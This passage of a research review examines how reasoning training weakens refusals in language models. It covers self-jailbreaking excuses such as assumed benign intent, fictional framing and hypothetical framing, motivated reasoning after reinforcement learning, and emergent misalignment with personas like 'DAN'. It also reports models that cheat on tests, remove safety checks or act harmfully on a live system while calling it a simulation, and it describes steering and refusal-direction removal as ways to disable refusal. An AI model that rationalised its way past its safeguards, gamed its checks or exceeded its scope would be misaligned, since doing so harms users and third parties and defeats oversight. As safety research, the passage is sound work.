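The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In both models studied, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine was negative in the middle and later layers. It averaged about −0.13, an angle of roughly 97 degrees, in the layers where fine-tuning affected harmful prompts most relative to harmless ones. Better reasoning thus pushes slightly against refusal, but most of the change is in other directions.

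Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples with chains of thought raised the harmful rate from 10.0% to 20.3% for the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the larger one. The larger model's activations moved away from refusal in all the layers just described. The smaller model's activations moved toward refusal in some layers and away from it in others, and the average shift was close to zero. The geometric explanation therefore fits the larger model better.

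After the fine-tuning, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harm but no longer acts on it, which resembles what Tian and colleagues found in their coding models. Their conclusion overstates the change, since the fine-tuned models still declined 75% to 80% of the harmful requests.

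An intervention provides better evidence. When the researchers penalized movement along the safety direction during training, the rates of harmful responses ended at 10.0% and 11.3%, no higher than before fine-tuning.

They count a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if safety falls while reasoning ability holds steady or improves. None of their other tests met that standard. Gemma 3 4B's harmful rate fell from 12.7% to 5.0%, and Ministral 3 3B's from 34.0% to 30.7%, and both models became worse at competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning scores also fell when it was trained on a different mathematics dataset.

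Qwen2.5-14B is a clearer counterexample. Two training runs lowered its harmful rate from 7.0% to 6.3% and 4.7%, while its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 38.4% to 46.7% and 44.2%. Harmless reasoning training can therefore improve reasoning without weakening refusals, but researchers can't yet predict which models' refusals it will weaken. Other work has found that such training can also lead models to reason their way around their own safety training, a behavior called self-jailbreaking.

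### Whether verifiable rewards preserve safety

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. Cho, Song and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without reducing safety.

Their argument starts from a training objective that rewards correct answers and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point:

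objective = average success − β × KL divergence from the starting model,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model can respond to a prompt in many ways. The starting model gives response *r* a probability *p*(*r*), and that response has a success rate *g*(*r*) and a safety rate *s*(*r*), both between 0 and 1. The model that maximizes the objective gives each response a new probability proportional to

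*p*(*r*) × *w*(*r*), where *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*) / β).

Successful responses become more common, and the effect is stronger when β is small. What happens to safety depends on whether the successful responses are also the unsafe ones. The researchers show that the change in average safety can't exceed

|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*],

where the covariance and the average E are taken over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

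Suppose 90% of the starting model's responses to a prompt are safe and β is 1. If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to succeed, the safe share remains 90%. If only the unsafe responses succeed, each has a weight of about 2.72, while each safe response has a weight of 1. The unsafe share then rises from 10% to 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.9), or about 23%. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9%. Someone who trains with a grader that rewards compliance is deliberately creating the case in which only unsafe responses succeed.

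Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit that doesn't require knowing how success and safety are related. It is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the trained model's probabilities are from the original ones. In the example with β at 1, the limit is 44 points, while safety actually changes by 13. With β at 0.1, the limit is about 300 points, which is too large to rule out any change in safety.

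A more serious problem is that the reward and the penalty apply only to the training prompts. If those are mathematics problems, the objective doesn't constrain how the model responds to harmful requests. The model uses the same weights for mathematics and for harmful requests, so learning mathematics could change its refusals without affecting the reward or the penalty. The proof doesn't rule out reasoning-induced misalignment, which would be a change of this kind.

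Models were tested before and after training with 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets. According to HarmBench's classifier, reinforcement learning lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 24.8.

The training method may not account for all of this large difference. Three of the six models trained with reinforcement learning started without instruction tuning, so they probably refused few harmful requests even before that training. Both supervised models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which refused more. The researchers trained their own reinforcement learning models on GSM8K and stopped early, so those models may also have changed less overall.

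OLMo 3 provides another test, because its developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with a separate version for each type of task. Latif and colleagues found that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts and 35.4% of AILuminate prompts. The mathematics version did so for 35.1% and 39.2%, and the coding version was safer than the base model on both benchmarks. The version for general requests was much less safe, at 55.7% and 59.3%, but a program can rarely check the answers to such requests, so this result may be weak evidence about verifiable rewards. These results don't show whether established refusals would survive the training, because the base model hadn't learned many.

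Some models trained with reinforcement learning refuse less than related models, as R1 did on the code interpreter test. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B, may be another example. On 200 harmful prompts with eight responses each, 15.4% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B. But the developers of both R1 and VibeThinker-3B combined several training techniques, so neither result shows that verifiable rewards caused the loss of safety.

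The evidence favors Cho and colleagues' ranking of the two methods. Supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought has caused the clearest losses of safety, while any losses seen so far after reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could have come from other training. A fair test would apply both methods to the same safety-trained model using the same problems, stop each at the same gain in mathematics, and measure refusals with thinking on and off.

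## How models justify harmful answers in their chains of thought

Before giving a harmful answer, a reasoning model often writes down why the answer is acceptable. This justification may be part of what makes the model comply, or the model may have been going to comply anyway and written a justification to fit. Both kinds can read exactly the same, so we can't tell them apart from the text alone. In other cases, the model offers no justification and openly presents itself as a bad character.

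### Self-jailbreaking after harmless training

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe models that bypass their safety training through their own reasoning, without any excuse or trick from the user. One of their prompts was a request for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model recognized the problem, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though the prompt contained nothing about security testing, and answered. This model gave the professional role to the user, unlike the R1 student that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned, which gave one to itself.

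The researchers tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including two distilled from DeepSeek. Developers had trained these models on mathematics, code and similar problems, not on harmful examples. Attack success rates on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts were below 5% before this training and between 60% and 95% after it.

Part of this increase may come from the scoring. GPT-5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a success, even for a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. This may help explain why the increase is much larger than the 10 to 12 points that Zhu and colleagues measured after harmless reasoning training. The models here also had at most 500 tokens for each chain of thought, which left them little room to reconsider.

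The comparison is most reliable for s1.1, whose developers trained ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems with written reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter version had an attack success rate of 80.2%. The starting point is less clear for some other models, because DeepSeek's smaller distilled models did not begin as instruction-tuned models.

Yong and Bach list two of the nine models, Nemotron and UniReason, as trained only with reinforcement learning. Their results don't establish that verifiable rewards weaken refusals, because they don't separate the effect of the rewards from how the models behaved before this training. Nemotron started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and the paper gives UniReason's starting model only as "Qwen3", without saying which version.

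GPT-5 also searched the chains of thought for self-jailbreaking. The researchers checked its accuracy on 250 examples they had labeled by hand, which contained nearly 8,300 sentences. When GPT-5 reported self-jailbreaking, it was right 93.9% of the time, and it found 93.0% of the chains of thought that contained self-jailbreaking. By GPT-5's count, self-jailbreaking occurred in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

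The models don't seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. The researchers found none of the most common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the training examples for s1.1.

The models still recognized harmful requests. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labeled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT prompts unsafe. This labeling test is weaker evidence than it looks, because every prompt in it was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

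Mao, Zhang and colleagues independently found the same behavior in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025). They used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes jailbreak tricks, so the user had sometimes supplied part of the model's excuse. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the model recognized the harm and then overrode its own judgment. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%.

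These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's, perhaps because Mao and colleagues count more kinds of behavior. In each of five models, the most common kind was assuming that adding a warning made a harmful answer acceptable (57% to 59% of cases). Reinterpreting the user's aim as harmless made up 37% to 41%, and faulty logic made up the remaining 2% to 5%. For R1, reinterpreting the aim would account for about 38% of all unsafe answers (40.9% of 93.7%), within the range that Yong and Bach found.

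### What the excuses change inside the model

Yong and Bach examined the activations of s1.1-7B to find out whether the excuses had any effect. They looked for one direction that represents compliance and another that represents perceived harmfulness.

They found the directions for compliance and perceived harmfulness in the original Qwen model, using 100 questions from XSTest. For compliance, they told the model either to help with everything or to decline everything, and took the difference between its average activations in the two conditions. They did the same for perceived harmfulness, telling the model to classify every question as unsafe or every question as safe. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, so a model's activations can change along one without changing much along the other.

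The researchers then measured where s1.1-7B stood after each sentence of its reasoning. At each layer, the score for a direction is

score = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*V*‖,

where *h* is the model's activations at the last token of the sentence, *v* is the direction at that layer, and ‖*V*‖ is the combined length of the directions at all layers. A higher score means that the activations point further toward compliance, or toward seeing the request as harmful.

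In one example, a user asked how to create a website promoting hatred. The model first noted that this might be illegal. It then suggested that the user could be curious or writing a story, and later that they could be a student researching extremism. Around these sentences, the compliance score rose and the perceived harmfulness score fell. The model eventually treated the site as education or satire and answered.

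To check whether scores drift like this during any long chain of thought, the researchers took 102 hand-labeled cases, returned to the point just before an excuse, and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained one. The original excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed them by only −0.2 and +0.1.

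The table shows the changes for each type of excuse. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons between rows matter.

| Excuse | What the model supposes | Compliance | Perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign intent | The user has a legitimate purpose | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Hypothetical situation | Nobody will act on the answer | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Positive rationalization | Answering could do some good | +3.2 | −3.3 |
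| Educational purpose | The user is studying the subject | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Fictional scenario | The answer is for a story | +2.9 | −3.0 |
| Legal speculation | The law may allow an exception | +2.6 | −1.9 |

Every type of justification moved the model toward compliance and away from seeing the request as harmful. Benign intent, hypothetical situations and positive rationalization were among the most common types in 100 cases the researchers classified from five models.

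The researchers also tried to reverse the effect by steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request. When the researchers pushed the activations toward perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, the model refused more often, especially when the push was stronger. Pushing away from compliance also helped.

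There is good evidence that excuses change how the model represents a request, and that this representation affects refusal. The evidence that the excuse causes the harmful answer is weaker. The published result of the rewriting test covers changes in the scores, but not whether the model then refused. A strong push toward perceived harmfulness might also make a model refuse when it has written no excuse.

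Another problem with the perceived harmfulness score is that its level depends on how the researchers calculate the direction. One method suggests that s1.1-7B represents the prompts as safe before it starts reasoning, while another suggests the opposite. Both methods show a drop in the score after an excuse.

When the researchers added s1.1-7B's excuses to StrongREJECT prompts, the excuses also got past the refusals of the original Qwen model and of safety-trained models from other families. In that test, though, the excuse was part of the user's prompt, as in an ordinary jailbreak.

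Other results suggest that the excuse is only part of the cause. The reasoning training had made s1.1-7B more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning. At the end of the prompt, its compliance score was already strongly positive, while the original Qwen model's was strongly negative.

Yong and Bach also trained a version of s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples mixed into its reasoning data. It refused more than 95% of the harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. Its compliance score was lower than the original model's, which may be why the excuses no longer led to harmful answers.

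### Motivated reasoning after reinforcement learning

In psychology, motivated reasoning means arguing toward a conclusion one already favors and downplaying whatever counts against it. Howe and Carroll tested whether reinforcement learning can produce such reasoning in language models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025). They rewarded a model for one kind of behavior, then gave it written principles that required the opposite.

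The experiment used five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, each fine-tuned with LoRA. One was rewarded for complying with harmful requests from HarmBench. The other four gave advice on choices unrelated to safety training. Two advised on choices between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble, with one rewarded for favoring the safe option and the other for favoring the risky one. The last two advised on choices between an immediate payoff and a larger delayed one, again with opposite rewards.

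In each round of training, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, each with a chain of thought and an answer. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, and trained the model toward the former and away from the latter. They repeated this for ten rounds. For the four choice tasks, a response scored 1 if it recommended the rewarded option and 0 otherwise. For HarmBench, another copy of Llama 3 8B rated compliance from 1 to 10, and the score was

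*s* = Σ *i* × *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the rating model gave to the number *i*. If it gave 8 and 10 a probability of 50% each, the response scored 9. Apart from a penalty for using the wrong format, nothing in the training was meant to shape the reasoning itself.

The researchers then tested each version on about 60 new prompts, using a system prompt with principles that opposed what it had been rewarded for. The version rewarded for harmful answers, for example, was told to consider the user's intent and the possible risks. As training went on, all five versions followed their principles less often, and their justifications grew more strained.

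One model trained to prefer immediate payoffs recommended one even though its principles favored long-term value. It misread a principle about helpfulness as support and dismissed the later reward by writing "I may not even need it in a year". Another model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to fight racism. This pattern appeared in the harmless tasks as well as on HarmBench, regardless of which option training had rewarded. It therefore seems to come from a conflict between training and instructions, not from anything specific to harmful content.

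Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The researchers first tried Llama 3 8B as the judge but disagreed with many of its verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to score most of the HarmBench responses.

To check the judge, one of the researchers rated 50 responses from the model trained on immediate payoffs. The human and the judge gave the same score in 27 cases and came within one point of each other in 46. The researchers also divided the scores into genuine (1 or 2) and motivated (3 to 5) and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

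κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result was 0.802, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is strong agreement, but it comes from one human rater and one harmless task, so the judge may be less accurate on harmful requests.

As training went on, the justifications also led a small monitoring model to approve more answers that it had correctly flagged when given the answers alone.

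Howe and Carroll's setup for the four choice tasks may have encouraged motivated reasoning. Their main test told the model to state which answer seemed correct before working through the principles, which invites it to defend a choice it has already stated. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one pass and has the instruction to address the principles from the start. They also ran a stricter test that told the model to follow the principles. The models did so more often on average, but in most settings they still followed the principles less as training continued.

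The study covers one model family, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. Llama 3 8B also learned to write a separate chain of thought during the same training that taught it the rewarded behavior. A model with established reasoning habits, or one trained with deliberative alignment, might respond differently to conflicting principles.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which misstates how the model reached its answer. A model swayed by its own bad argument reasons in a biased way, but its chain of thought still accurately records how it reached its answer. A model could also write a careful, balanced argument that had no influence on its answer. Their judge rated only the quality of the argument, so its scores don't show whether the argument affected the answer.

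### Excuses for a choice already settled

If a model has settled on an answer in advance, its activations might reveal this before it writes any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using multiple-choice questions and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a statement that an expert had chosen a particular option. If the hint made the model switch to that option, they labeled its reasoning as motivated, however good the argument sounded.

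They then trained probes to predict these labels from the model's activations, excluding cases where the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Probes using activations from before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the entire chain of thought. Probes using activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had favored. It was accurate at the start of the chain of thought, close to chance in the middle, and more accurate again near the end. The model seems to return to the hinted option as it approaches its answer, even though the text never mentions the hint.

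These findings are consistent with the model having at least partly chosen its answer in advance, but they don't prove it. The probes may instead have detected that the model was unsure of the answer, which would make it easier to sway regardless of what it wrote next. Hints changed answers more often on commonsense questions than on algebra problems, which fits this explanation. The questions also weren't harmful, so the findings may not apply to refusals.

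Anthropic found evidence of a similar problem in a much more capable model. In a 2026 cybersecurity exercise, the instructions told Claude Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, where it took harmful actions. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

The model could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

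Changing the model's stated belief had little effect on its behavior. Anthropic returned to a point just before the model committed to a harmful plan, added signs that the target was real, and had the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. An unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system did stop the model from following its original plan.

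The model's recent actions also influenced it. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made it stop 90% of the time when placed last in its context, but only 40% when placed three turns earlier. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore looks more like a justification for continuing than the reason it acted.

Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common during training, and Anthropic's newer models showed less of it. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model's reasoning more biased. The finding is compatible with Howe and Carroll's results, since they rewarded behavior that directly opposed the later principles.

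### Open statements of bad intent

Some retrained models write that they are playing a character who would give a harmful answer, rather than arguing that the answer is acceptable. Researchers have seen this in emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example of emergent misalignment in which GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

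*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes the same effect in o3-mini after reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or cars. The OpenAI team tested the model on 44 unrelated prompts, including one about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misaligned responses became more common as training went on.

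In its chains of thought, the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. The retrained models sometimes referred to another character instead, such as a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a persona that users have written into prompts to jailbreak ChatGPT. An o3-mini grader found that models rewarded for wrong advice referred to other personas on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice did.

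None of the training answers showed the models how to write as these bad personas. Self-jailbreaking models also invent what users normally write into a jailbreak. But they still argue that a good assistant could answer, which a model that adopts a bad persona no longer has to do.

Safety training gave some protection against this effect. A version of o3-mini trained without safety data became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary version. But prior safety training made no meaningful difference in the team's supervised fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own responses.

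It isn't clear whether naming a persona helps cause the bad answers. The team's evidence from inside a model comes from GPT-4o, which doesn't write a separate chain of thought. Using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into individual features, they found a feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. A persona can therefore affect a model's behavior without being named in writing. When o3-mini does name one, the text may only reflect a change that has already happened in its activations.

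Rewarding bad behavior doesn't always make a model openly malicious. Another model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time because its grader didn't detect the cheating. It gave no misaligned responses to the 44 prompts, but it became more likely to remove safety checks that stood in the way of its task and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer.

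Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found similarly uneven effects in open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two OLMo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on programming tasks with tests that were easy to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. All four still learned to cheat in most training settings, but they didn't consistently become misaligned in other situations, and gpt-oss-120b showed almost no increase in misalignment.

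Some of these models worked on a genuine solution in their chains of thought, then submitted code that cheated. Their reasoning didn't mention the cheating, and it contained no excuses or statements of bad intent. Golechha and colleagues saw this more often in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model when training included a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, while the reward changed the code that followed.

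## Where in the chain of thought the decision to refuse is made

It matters when a model decides whether to refuse, because a justification written after the decision can't have influenced it. Unlike an ordinary chat model, which has to decide by its first token, a reasoning model could decide before its chain of thought, during it, or as it moves on to the answer. If it decides before, safety training that works through the reasoning, such as deliberative alignment, may have less effect than the chain of thought suggests. If it decides during the reasoning, the chain of thought can protect the model, but anyone able to alter that reasoning can also change the decision.

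### Same prompt, different chains of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues, who released the first version of their study in July 2025, tested three distilled models and gpt-oss-20b. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and added 500 more borderline ones for this test because gpt-oss-20b refused most of the original set.

Each model wrote five chains of thought for every prompt and five answers from each chain, for up to 25 answers per prompt. Each answer received a StrongREJECT score from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The researchers compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation of the scores from a single chain.

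They explain the comparison with a prompt that has two chains of thought. Every answer from one chain scores 0, and every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation of all the scores is 0.5, but within each chain it is 0, so the choice of chain accounts for all the variation. If the chain made no difference, both chains would lead to a similar mixture of 0s and 1s, and holding the chain fixed would hardly reduce the standard deviation.

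| Model | Average score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain of thought reduced the standard deviation by 38% to 49% in the distilled models and by 93% in gpt-oss-20b, whose answer was almost certain once it had written its reasoning.

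These averages somewhat overstate the effect of the chain. Suppose a model complies in one of its 25 answers purely by chance. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.2. Four of the five chains contain only refusals, so their standard deviation is 0, while the fifth chain's is about 0.4. The average within chains is therefore 0.08. The standard deviation falls by more than half even though the chain made no difference. This can't explain a fall of 93%, but it may account for part of the smaller falls.

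Individual prompts give clearer evidence. In response to a request to teach someone identity theft, the distilled Llama model produced five chains of thought. Three led to refusal in all ten sampled answers, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten.

The test is less informative about prompts that always get the same outcome, because a model could decide to refuse them before it starts reasoning, or it could reach the same conclusion in every chain.

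### How early the outcome settles

To find out which part of the chain mattered, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only its first sentence and had the model write the rest of the reasoning and the answer ten times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. For each model, they chose 32 prompts for which the standard deviation was at least 0.43 across all answers but no more than 0.03 within a chain.

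On these prompts, the distilled Llama model's first sentence often determined the outcome. For the identity theft prompt, one opening described someone asking the model for help, and the answers that followed scored an average of 0.00 over 15 attempts. Another opening had almost the same content but was written as if the model were working out the question for itself, and the answers that followed it scored an average of 0.98.

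The same two openings gave average scores of 0.13 and 1.00 in DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model. Both students may have learned the association from R1, their shared teacher, though the researchers didn't test R1. But for several other prompts, some openings led to average scores between 0.3 and 0.6, so the outcome still depended on what came next.

In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually during the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a student model the form of deliberation without its full function. But gpt-oss-20b is also larger than the distilled Llama model and had explicit safety training, either of which could explain the difference.

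*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a small experiment in which gpt-oss-20b's refusal could be switched on during its reasoning in all seven cases tried and off in six of ten. A Llama model, by contrast, decided early whether to refuse.

### Predicting the outcome before any reasoning

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (June 2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora reached a more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning. They trained a probe to predict whether a model's final answer would be a refusal, using only the activations at the first token of its chain of thought. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that sound dangerous.

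The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing gives 0.5. A control that saw only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so the useful information was in the activations. This information became much easier to read near the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The researchers next asked how much the outcome still varied after part of the reasoning. They had each model write eight chains of thought per prompt, cut them off at different points, and sampled eight final answers from each shortened chain. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, then

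continuation variance = 4*q*(1 − *q*).

If four of the eight answers are refusals, *q* is 0.5 and the variance is 1, its maximum. The variance is about 0.44 if seven are refusals and 0 if all eight are. For eight fair coin flips, the variance would average 0.875 rather than 1, because the flips often don't split evenly.

After the first 20% of the thinking, the average variance across prompts was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further with longer parts of the chain. Ri and colleagues conclude that outcomes rarely change after that point. Some prompts could still have an open outcome, though, because an average of 0.2 could come from one prompt in five with a variance of 1 and four with a variance of 0.

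Models sometimes appear to switch between refusing and complying later in the chain of thought. To study this, the researchers had three commercial language models label each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once. For each switch, the researchers sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after.

About 74% of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. So a chain of thought can look like a debate even when the outcome is no longer in doubt.

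The remaining switches do look like deliberation. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time. These switches made up about 28% of all switches in gpt-oss-20b but only 8% in Qwen3-8B, which fits the gradual pattern Yamaguchi and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b.

Safety training didn't reliably make the reasoning more influential. When Ri and colleagues trained the models on safety reasoning from other sources, the first-token probe became less accurate, but the number of influential switches stayed about the same. Methods that trained a model on its own reasoning reduced that number.

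### Why both results can be true

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought affects refusal, while Ri and colleagues could largely predict refusal before the chain began. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies used different prompts. For their sentence-by-sentence results, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts because different chains led to different outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts, including many that get the same outcome almost every time.

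The probe was also trained on only one response per prompt, and the activations at the first token depend mostly on the prompt. It could therefore do well by learning which prompts a model usually refuses. Suppose 90% of prompts each get the same outcome every time and the other 10% are refused half the time. A probe that had learned only the usual outcomes would be right 95% of the time, but it would do no better than chance on the prompts where the chain of thought makes the difference.

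Continuation variance has a different limit. Ri and colleagues sampled final answers from the shortened chains, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning first. If a model always refused when stopped after 20% of its thinking but always complied after finishing, the variance would be zero at both points, even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome.

Ri and colleagues compared models' answers with and without thinking. For 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, turning thinking on did not change whether the model usually refused or complied. Nor did it improve the models' judgment overall. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both.

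Thinking can matter more when a harmful request is disguised. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B refused nearly all plainly harmful requests with thinking on or off. When the requests were disguised in one particular way, it refused 92.3% with thinking off but 57.4% with long thinking, so the outcome must have changed for at least a third of them. Other disguises had smaller effects, and one comparison, between DeepSeek's R1 and V3, showed no loss. The researchers suggest that a long chain draws the model's attention away from the original request.

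### Predicting refusal and causing it

Even if early activations predicted the outcome perfectly, that wouldn't show that they cause it directly, because they might work by shaping the reasoning, which then shapes the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model's activations toward compliance and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

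| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Toward compliance | Original | 39% |
| Toward compliance | None | 70% |
| Toward compliance | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering worked much better when it could also change the reasoning. The rewritten reasoning reversed almost half of the refusals even without steering while the model wrote its answer. In this model, both the activations and the text of the reasoning contribute to refusal.

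The original reasoning also seems to have helped maintain the refusal, since steering worked better without it. But the researchers don't report how often the model complied when it had neither steering nor a chain of thought, so removing the chain may have weakened refusal by itself. They also didn't test which sentences in the chain mattered.

The first token can also have a large effect. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled models with instruction-tuned relatives. Their internal refusal signals were fairly similar while they processed a harmful prompt. The signal then dropped in the distilled models at the first token they wrote, usually a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse.

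Making the chain of thought begin with a single safety-related word cut the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% for the distilled Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompt therefore had not already fixed the outcome. The early activations may predict the outcome well only because the model usually continues in the same way.

Putting a longer safety phrase in the first word's position raised the Llama model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 22.4%, so these results don't show that a safer first word improves the model's judgment. The drop in the refusal signal was much smaller in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so it may not fully explain why changing the first word helps.

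Other evidence suggests that the decision is made at the end of the chain. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a probe to estimate, at each token, how likely a model was to refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including some distilled from DeepSeek's, the estimate stayed high throughout the thinking and fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. In better-aligned models, it fell little or not at all. Cutting the thinking short made refusals more common.

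This does not necessarily contradict the finding that the signal collapses at the start, because the two studies measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe to separate refusals of harmful prompts from replies to ordinary ones, so a high score may mean only that the model detects a harmful subject. Still, weakening a small set of attention heads that suppressed refusal lowered attack success below 10% in poorly aligned models, so the end of the chain probably does affect whether the model refuses.

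Findings on when models make other kinds of decisions are also mixed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a reasoning model wrote any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Steering the early signal they used for prediction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often justified the new choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents typically committed to an action around the middle of their reasoning.

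### Removing the refusal direction

If refusal depends on both activations and text, disabling it should be harder for an attacker who changes only the activations. Earlier work found that removing a single direction from the activations of ordinary chat models reliably disables refusal and does little damage to other abilities. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the same on their four reasoning models.

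They found the refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activations when it complied from its average activations when it refused. They then removed that direction at every layer and token:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*,

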